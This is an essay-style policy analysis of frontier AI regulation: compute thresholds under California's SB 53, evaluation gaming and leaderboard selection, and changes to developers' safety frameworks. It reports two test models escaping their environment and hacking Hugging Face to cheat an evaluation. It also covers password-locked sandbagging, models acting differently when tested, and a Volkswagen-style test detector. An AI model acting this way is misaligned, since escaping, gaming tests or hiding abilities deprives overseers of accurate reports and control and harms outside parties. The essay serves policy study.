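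Economists call a threshold like SB 53's a notch because crossing it by even one operation triggers the full cost of complying. An invented example can show which training runs a notch would affect. Suppose 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, the figure SB 1047 paired with that much compute, and complying costs $5 million per model. Suppose also that each doubling of compute adds the same value to a model, and that every developer has planned its most profitable run, so the last bit of compute adds exactly as much value as it costs.

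A developer that planned a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cuts it to 10²⁶ gets a model worth $21.9 million less but saves $20 million on compute. The net loss of $1.9 million is less than the $5 million it avoids, so the developer is better off shrinking the run. In general, if the planned run is C × 10²⁶ FLOP, the net loss in millions of dollars is 100 × (C ln C − C + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm.

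| Planned run (10²⁶ FLOP) | Value lost | Compute saved | Net loss from shrinking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $10.5m | $10m | $0.5m | Shrink |
| 1.2 | $21.9m | $20m | $1.9m | Shrink |
| 1.3 | $34.1m | $30m | $4.1m | Shrink |
| 1.5 | $60.8m | $50m | $10.8m | Comply |
| 2 | $138.6m | $100m | $38.6m | Comply |
| 4 | $554.5m | $300m | $254.5m | Comply |

The developer is indifferent between shrinking the run and complying when the planned run is about 1.33 × 10²⁶. It shrinks runs below that size if they would cross the threshold, and complies for larger ones. Small cuts lose the developer very little value because it first gives up the compute it values least, so even a duty with a low compliance cost will affect some runs. But the loss grows quickly with the size of the cut. If compliance cost $1 million, the affected range would end at about 1.14 × 10²⁶, and even at $50 million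 it would reach only about 2.16 × 10²⁶. A developer would not cut a run of 4 × 10²⁶ to a quarter of its size to avoid any plausible amount of paperwork.

Staying below a compute threshold may save a developer less than the full cost of compliance. Transparency reports are required for individual models, but a safety framework covers the whole company, so a large developer that has trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP already needs a framework. Keeping its next model below the threshold mainly spares it another report.

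### Looking for a gap above the threshold

If developers behaved as in the table, they would train models planned at 1 to 1.33 × 10²⁶ FLOP with just under 10²⁶ instead, leaving a gap above the threshold and a surplus below it. Researchers look for this pattern, called bunching, by fitting a smooth curve to the distribution well away from the threshold, extending it through the affected range, and comparing it with the actual distribution. The size of the surplus indicates how many developers responded, and the width of the gap indicates how much compute they were willing to give up.

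Tax records suit this method well. In 2013, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem applied it to Pakistan's income tax, where earning slightly more could raise the tax rate on a person's whole income. They found that incomes clearly bunched just below the points where the rate rose. But many taxpayers remained just above those points, even though they would have taken home more by earning less. Kleven and Waseem attributed this to frictions such as inattention. An AI developer with a legal department is unlikely to be affected by such frictions.

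French employment law is a closer comparison because it also regulates firms by size. A firm with 50 employees must meet extra obligations, including setting up a works council. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that the number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Philippe Askenazy and colleagues later compared different official records and concluded that much of this drop came from firms under-reporting their staff. A regulator who relied on declared figures would have mistaken the under-reporting for firms actually staying small. AI regulators could make the same mistake, because developers calculate their own compute totals.

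The same test would reveal very little about AI at present, because Epoch AI's public database contains so few large models. It lists about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If that density on a log scale continued above the 10²⁶ threshold, we would expect about two models between 1 and 1.33 × 10²⁶, and the range would be empty by chance about one time in six. Errors of a factor of two in the compute estimates would also hide a gap this narrow.

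The database has also changed for reasons unrelated to training. Pistillo and Villalobos drew from it a figure of around twenty models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, but the May 2026 figures add up to about eighteen. A running total can't fall, so the two counts must differ in what they include or in how Epoch made the estimates.

There is also no clean period before the threshold to use for comparison. The executive order made the 10²⁶ threshold familiar in October 2023, and no known model had passed it by the end of 2024. Every developer that has trained a model of that size knew that governments were interested in the threshold.

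### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company needs to train its Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of the models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability. Some took considerably less. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs don't grow much.

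The total apparently includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Leaving out the later stages of training therefore can't explain the disclosure. "Most" still allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to the post that the most powerful Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶.

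Nesov's reply also suggests how uncertain outside estimates are, because different sets of reasonable assumptions can give totals that differ by a factor of four. Nesov had estimated from chips and prices that the initial training of one group of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To explain a total four times lower, Nesov now changes several assumptions at once, including the precision of the arithmetic, how fully the chips were used and how much data each parameter needed.

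The disclosure weakens a premise of the case for thresholds. Transformer's article relied on the observation that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, which was a fair description of 2024. If models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP have since advanced the state of the art, the threshold misses some of the models it was designed to catch.

But did Anthropic keep these models small because of the rules? Several things suggest that it didn't:

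- A developer avoiding a notch stops just below it, because any further cut costs more and gains nothing. McCandlish says that some models were well below.
- A method that halves the compute of a 2 × 10²⁶ run saves $100 million at the prices in the example above, against $5 million in compliance costs. Anthropic would want such a method under any law.
- The EU's full duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 0.8 × 10²⁶ and sold in Europe has escaped the American state laws but not the stricter European ones.
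- Anthropic has asked for a lower American threshold. A company that had arranged its training to stay below the current one would have little reason to do that.

This evidence is not conclusive. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no dates for when Anthropic adopted its methods, and the company has an interest in being seen as efficient. More efficient training also doesn't fully explain smaller runs, because developers that learn to do more with the same compute have usually used it to build a better model. Anthropic may have used the saved compute to serve customers or run experiments for ordinary business reasons, but a run kept small to avoid a rule would look the same from outside.

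The evidence favours efficiency as the explanation, at least for this one company, and no published evidence shows that any developer has cut a training run to stay under a legal threshold. Either way, a capable model goes uncovered, but the cause affects how well a lower threshold would work. A lower threshold will cover models that became smaller through ordinary progress until the next round of improvements, but developers who were avoiding the rule may respond by cutting their training runs again.

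### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California's frontier AI law had been in force for half a year but did not require OpenAI to report the incident, which the company disclosed voluntarily. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

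According to IT之家, McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. That could be right, since SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models. If both of OpenAI's models were below the threshold, nothing they did could have been a reportable incident. But outsiders can't check, because OpenAI, like its competitors, keeps its compute totals secret.

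Even if the models were above the threshold, the definition of an incident was an obstacle. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other from the developer losing control of the model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk (mass casualties or enormous damage) that has materialised. The models in the Hugging Face breach were plainly out of control, but nobody was hurt, and the breach fits none of these categories.

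The fourth kind is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Models that break out of a test environment to cheat arguably meet this description. One could also argue that they exploited a security flaw without deceiving anyone, or that the breach revealed a danger without increasing it. The state evidently did not consider the condition met.

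OpenAI itself treats the definition as the problem in its proposal. In August the company, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, and it applies even if no one is injured.

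California's Government Operations Agency reviewed the law in November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the agency recommended that the state expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and development, and set baseline standards for all AI companies. The first two deal with what counts as an incident and when oversight begins. The third concerns who is covered, which is the gap McCandlish identified.

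Both the threshold and the definition therefore needed fixing, though only the definition certainly mattered in this case. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP without changing the definition would very likely have left the breach unreported. A better definition alone would have covered the breach only if at least one of the models was above the present threshold.

State officials could not have fixed either gap by themselves. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power to adjust which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report containing recommendations, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The same round of changes excluded models below the compute threshold.

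### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as a starting point. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers' models. McCandlish accepts that this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds. Anthropic can't be sure of this because it doesn't know how much compute they use.

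David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked a proposed 10²⁵-FLOP threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks said leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. He argued that the rule would therefore cover developers of much less capable models, and that its cost would burden small companies most and help large ones.

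They disagree first about how wide the margin is between the threshold and anything dangerous. Sacks's comparison suggests it is wide. If McCandlish is right that some frontier models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the margin for those models is less than a factor of ten, and the current threshold is already too high to cover them. McCandlish spoke four days after Sacks, so Sacks was relying on what outsiders then believed.

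Sacks's point about cost is sound, though limited. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $10 million, so $5 million of compliance would add 50%, compared with 5% for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The same duties also produce more avoidance when they apply to cheaper models. Developers would find it worthwhile to shrink any run planned at up to about 2.2 times a 10²⁵ threshold, compared with 1.33 times a 10²⁶ threshold.

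How much this counts against Anthropic's proposal depends on which developers it would cover. If the lower threshold applies only to large developers, as IT之家 describes it, a start-up training a $10 million model would have no obligations until it grew. The American state laws already reserve their heavier duties for companies with large revenues, which can afford a few million dollars per model. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress adopted the 10²⁵ threshold without a revenue condition, as the EU has done.

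Established companies may still gain from stricter rules that they can afford. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules OpenAI requested from California could protect it from newer rivals by adding costs, but also that the safeguards might be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom that small teams often can't absorb compliance costs. If a proposal benefits the company making it, that is a reason to look closely at who pays, but it doesn't settle whether 10²⁵ is the better threshold.

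California's Department of Technology must weigh these arguments in its recommendations to the legislature, which are due by 1 January. Under the criteria in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, it should prefer definitions that are simple, that let developers know before training whether they are covered, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold at either level meets the first two criteria, but it will meet the third only if developers have to show someone their totals. Until last week, the state could not have known that most of a leading developer's new models were below its threshold.

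## What happens to evaluations when their results have consequences?

If compute thresholds miss capable models, regulators could look directly at what models can do. Heim and Koessler already wanted test results to determine a developer's further duties. None of the four main laws sets a test score at which duties begin. But the EU's AI Office can consider test results when deciding whether to designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and many developers promise in their safety frameworks to add safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability. Usually the developer runs the tests itself or decides who does.

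That lets the developer choose the tests and decide how hard to work at drawing out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. A model can do much better with good tools, careful instructions and several attempts at each problem. In early 2025 the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. OpenAI had used different software to steer the model through the tasks, so both could have reported their scores honestly.

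The developer also chooses which version of a model is tested. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the ranking site Chatbot Arena. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower when it was later added to the site. Finally, the developer decides which results to publish.

Companies that sell models want high scores. Willison (2025) observed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by that site's rankings. If a rule adds duties when a model proves dangerous, developers have a reason to seek low scores instead, and they can use the same choices that raise scores to lower them. Most of the evidence so far comes from marketing, where scores have mattered for longer.

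### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited LMArena using records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to count the unreleased models that developers were testing under false names. They traced 27 of these to Meta, shortly before it launched Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision, for a total of 43. They found no such models from academic labs. LMArena published scores only for models that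 the public could use, so a developer could test many variants and release whichever scored best.

Outsiders could not see the private scores, so Singh and colleagues tried the tactic themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Then they submitted two different candidates for the final version of a larger model. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

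Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena disputed much of the study. LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. It also says that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It particularly objected to a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The paper also reports this simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

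LMArena is right that the identical copies differed by an ordinary amount. With margins of error of about ±20 points, two copies of one model will differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer with many variants can exploit this noise, and the benefit is easy to calculate.

Suppose a developer tests n equally good variants, and each score equals the true score plus a random error that follows a bell curve. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is below x standard errors. The probability that all n errors are below x is then Φ(x)ⁿ, and the largest of them is on average

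E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

standard errors above zero, where φ is the height of the bell curve. If the ±20 margins are the usual 95% intervals, one standard error is about 10 points.

| Variants tested | E(n), in standard errors | Points by which the best score is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

With 27 equally good variants, the best score is about 20 points too high. A 20-point gap reflects a small difference in quality, but it could move a model past several competitors on a crowded leaderboard.

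The calculation doesn't show what Meta gained, because nobody outside the company knows whether it chose its variant by arena score, and the 27 variants were probably not equally good. If their true scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest-scoring one would be about 36 points above the average, with about 25 of those points reflecting real quality and 11 reflecting luck. This supports LMArena's argument that private testing helps developers find their best model, though readers of the leaderboard can't tell how much of the lead is luck.

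LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants inflates the score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The formula gives the same figure if the standard error is about 5 points instead of 10, which takes roughly four times as many votes. The inflation shrinks as the released model collects new votes, and halves once the model has as many new votes as old ones.

LMArena promised to label such scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Testing ten variants inflates a score about three quarters as much as testing 27, so a developer that stops at ten keeps most of the benefit and avoids the label.

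### Training on the test

A developer can also prepare a model for a particular test. On Chatbot Arena, for example, companies can keep the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment that fine-tuned versions of a model on a fixed training budget, changing only the share of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for the other tasks measured. LMArena, which runs the arena, replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to votes by people. That objection is fair for the arena ranking, but the experiment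 still shows that a benchmark score can double without a comparable improvement on other tasks.

Test questions can also get into the training data, sometimes by accident, because developers collect text from the web, where people post benchmarks. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote about a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Several families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of this. A regulator that relied on public questions might therefore misjudge mid-ranking models more than the leading ones.

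### When a low score pays

Selective reporting can lower a score as easily as it can raise one. For example, a rule might add duties when a model completes at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. If a model's true rate is 53% and the standard error of a single test run is 3 points, one run has a 16% chance of giving a result below 50%. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest result, the chance rises to 58%, and with ten runs it is 82%.

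A developer that wants a low score may not need to repeat the test. It could give the model fewer attempts or poor tools, or test a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, which will score badly whether or not the underlying model has the ability to fulfil them. All of these look much like a hurried test. Deliberately training the model to underperform is more serious, and Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is possible. They trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their general performance, and to show their full ability only when the prompt contained a password.

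Nobody has documented a developer hiding what its model can do in order to escape a rule. The temptation depends partly on whether customers will pay for the ability. They pay for a model that finds flaws in software, so a developer that hides this skill from a regulator may have to hide it from buyers too. Few customers pay for help with dangerous pathogens, so the developer has less reason to want a high score there. But announcing a dangerous ability can also be good publicity, because it shows customers that the model is powerful.

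Developers do sometimes report results that count against them. OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after its own tests showed that the model had crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports. A week later, Anthropic published a risk report in which it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed in the report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on some contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders still can't tell how much bad news developers hide.

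### Just under a factor of two

The same Anthropic report contains the best-documented difference between what a developer told the public and what it wrote privately. The difference concerns how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Under a policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic recognises a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold as met when Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

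The company's public report said in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

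METR judged that the published report understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had also criticised Anthropic's argument in the previous report, from February, for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

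The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters in practice only because the threshold is at 2, and the measurement is far too rough to separate them. A second METR study estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A developer in this position can stay below the threshold without lying by choosing a defensible analysis that gives a lower number.

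It is not known whether Anthropic did that on purpose, but Anthropic gave METR the private report that revealed the difference. The October estimate can't settle whether the August wording was fair, because it uses newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that including the latest internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic has responded to the findings on acceleration but apparently not to the criticism of its August wording. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, wrote to a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with the October study. According to Cotra, the company had told investors a month earlier that it "may imminently meet"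 the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

White (2026) also defended the company's redactions, while accepting that they make METR's work hard to verify. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic could also have blocked publication of another review, which covered the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that the company redacted nothing and that they kept all their conclusions. Even so, a veto brings back the problem of the 27 variants, because if developers can block the reviews they dislike, the published ones will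 be more favourable on average than the full set.

### Volkswagen's test detector

Volkswagen did more than choose among honest measurements. It built cars that recognised the official emissions test and behaved differently during it.

American regulators certified cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. The software in Volkswagen's diesels tracked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, which reduced wear and running costs. The car then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

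The discovery began with a study meant only to measure how cleanly American diesels ran in ordinary use. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars with portable measuring equipment on board. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the excess.

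Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the repaired cars under varied conditions and still found too much pollution. In September 2015, after federal and Californian officials refused to approve its diesels for the following year without an explanation, the company admitted using software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. Moritz Contag and colleagues later extracted the code from the cars' engine computers and found that it compared the distance a car had covered over time with the profiles of standard tests.

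The laboratory results were accurate, so repeating the official test more carefully would only have confirmed them. The regulators needed a measurement that the car would not detect as a test. An AI developer could build a similar detector more easily, because it is simple to write a program that checks prompts against a list of known test questions. Secret tests and independent auditors are the obvious defences.

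A model may also behave differently in tests even if no one at the company planned it. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and some can tell when a situation looks artificial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. In such cases the developer is misled along with the regulator, so it isn't gaming the test, but it would be if it noticed the problem and hid it.

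An evaluator has to check for both possibilities. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged that the model was probably not holding back on purpose, though the review caught it cheating many times. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether anything could make the results misleading. *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence, but a checklist depends on the company answering honestly.

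### The work that nobody measures

Tests can distort a developer's work even if the developer never manipulates a score. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991, with a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays more for the measured tasks, the employee spends more effort on those and less on the rest. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

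A simple version applies the idea to a developer's safety team. The team spends an amount of effort t on dangers that the official tests cover and u on looking for dangers that they don't. The cost of this effort is

½t² + ½u² + k·t·u

where k, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two kinds of work compete for the same people and chips. The developer already has some reason to do both, worth m per unit of effort, and a rule adds a reward r for the tested work only. The most profitable choice is

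t = (m(1 − k) + r) / (1 − k²)

u = (m(1 − k) − k·r) / (1 − k²)

As long as k is above zero, a larger reward (r) always raises effort on tested work (t) and lowers effort on untested work (u). If m is 3 and k is 0.5, the team puts 2 units of effort into each when there is no rule. A reward of 1 raises tested work to 3.3 units and cuts untested work to 1.3. A reward of 3 raises tested work to 6 units, and the team stops looking for other dangers.

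In this example, each unit of untested work given up yields two extra units of tested work. That is a good exchange if the tests cover most of the danger. But if a unit of untested work prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of tested work, even a small reward makes the public less safe, and a larger one reduces safety further.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important task may do better to weaken the rewards for the tasks it can measure, or even to pay a fixed wage. Their argument depends on the tasks competing for effort. If a developer responds to a testing rule by hiring new staff, the tasks may barely compete, and the other work need not suffer. But experienced safety researchers and spare chips are scarce, so some competition is likely, at least at first. A regulator that doubles the penalty for failing a listed test should therefore expect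 better results on that test and find out what the team has stopped doing to get them.

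## Do disclosure rules change what developers do or only what they write?

SB 53 lets each large developer choose the tests and safeguards in its safety framework, then requires the developer to follow them. The text of the law in AGORA lists ten topics a framework must cover, including the capability thresholds the developer uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it protects unreleased model weights. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the law sets no minimum strength for safeguards.

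Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty if a developer breaks its framework. The developer may rewrite the framework at any time, provided it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one, so a developer can avoid a violation by withdrawing a commitment before breaking it.

### When is a promise worth making?

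A simple calculation shows what this does to a developer's incentives. Suppose a promise earns the developer b in trust from customers, staff and investors. Let p be the chance that the developer will later find the promise too costly to keep and break it, q the chance that someone can prove the breach, and L the loss if they do. The promise is worth making if

b > p × q × L

Suppose b is $2 million, every breach becomes public, and each one costs the developer $5 million in bad publicity. The developer will then make any promise that it has less than a 40% chance of breaking. SB 53's maximum fine raises L from $5 million to $6 million, which lowers the cut-off to 33%. The developer drops the promises it was least sure of keeping, which are probably the ones that would have constrained it most.

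A developer can get around this with vague wording. If replacing "will" with "may, where appropriate" halves the chance of proving a breach, the cut-off rises to 67%, and the developer can promise more than it did before the law while risking less. But if readers notice the change and the promise earns only $1 million in trust, the cut-off falls back to 33%. So vague wording helps the developer only when few people read frameworks closely.

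The same calculation can also lead to the response that legislators want. Once a developer has promised a safeguard, a larger L gives it a reason to build the safeguard early to avoid breaking the promise.

Pressure to promise more comes through b and has at times been strong. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Anthropic (2026) says its framework led staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because the company treated such safeguards as conditions for launching a model.

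However, a study cited in the same international report found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Part of the difference may be that customers can check for a watermark but can't see how a company guards its weights. A company that only wants to comply can start from a free template published by METR, which says it does not consider the template state-of-the-art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

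### Three companies' frameworks before and after

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last version before SB 53 took effect | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 |
| First major document after | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
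| Firmer | Regular public risk reports, which also cover some internal models | Covers manipulation again; no exception for rivals' releases | Earlier warning thresholds; stronger security |
| Looser or vaguer | No commitment to pause; some security standards now only recommendations | No fixed link between a model's risk tier and its safeguards | Unclear line between "significant" and "severe" harm |

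Anthropic made the largest retreat. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, and version 3.0 dropped this. Anthropic also turned its plan to secure model weights against hackers working for governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. It will now adopt such measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They first disliked the new version but came to prefer it to a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept.

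Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was competition. A careful company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones, and PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report a further justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Even a rule that a company writes for itself can evidently tempt it to report low test results.

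The new version appeared eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but there is little reason to think the law caused it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year, starting well before the law passed. Since October 2024, Anthropic had also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

SB 53 also no longer enforced the RSP. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and said the RSP would remain voluntary. It argued at the time that SB 53 would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Anthropic explained its later changes to the RSP at length, but SB 53 required it to justify changes only to the compliance framework.

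OpenAI had also loosened its voluntary framework before SB 53 became law. It had previously ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would consider releasing a "high risk" model with enough safeguards, and a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU, commits the company not to deploy a model until the remaining risk is acceptable, with no exception for rivals' releases. On this point the legal document is stricter than OpenAI's voluntary one. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable by "holistic judgment", and although the legal document sorts most dangers into three tiers, it doesn't specify which safeguards each tier requires.

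OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is a clear case of a rule that changed what a developer wrote and apparently little else. In April 2025 OpenAI removed large-scale manipulation from the risks it assessed before release, and said it would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, and OpenAI's 2026 framework covers it. However, the framework describes the company's approach as exploratory and sets no tiers for this risk. It also suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which is close to what OpenAI was already doing.

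Google DeepMind kept a single framework and tightened it. Version 3.1 added thresholds that trigger an assessment before a risk becomes severe, and extra security measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, calls the update a meaningful improvement but notes that outside experts take part only "as needed" and that the framework doesn't specify who can block a release.

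Under the same laws, one company relaxed its main commitments, another tightened them, and the third did some of both. The dates don't show how much of this was due to the laws and how much to competition or better knowledge of the risks. Even the "before" column may already reflect the laws, since Google DeepMind published version 3.0 after the EU's duties had begun and a week before California's governor signed SB 53.

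Anthropic and OpenAI have created legal documents separate from their voluntary ones, the only change that the companies themselves attribute to the laws. They have an innocent reason to do so, since a legal framework has to use the law's definitions and compute thresholds. But the separation also lets a developer earn trust with ambitious promises in the voluntary document while risking fines mainly for breaking the legal one. This protection from fines is incomplete, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers the voluntary document.

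### The Midas Project's allegation

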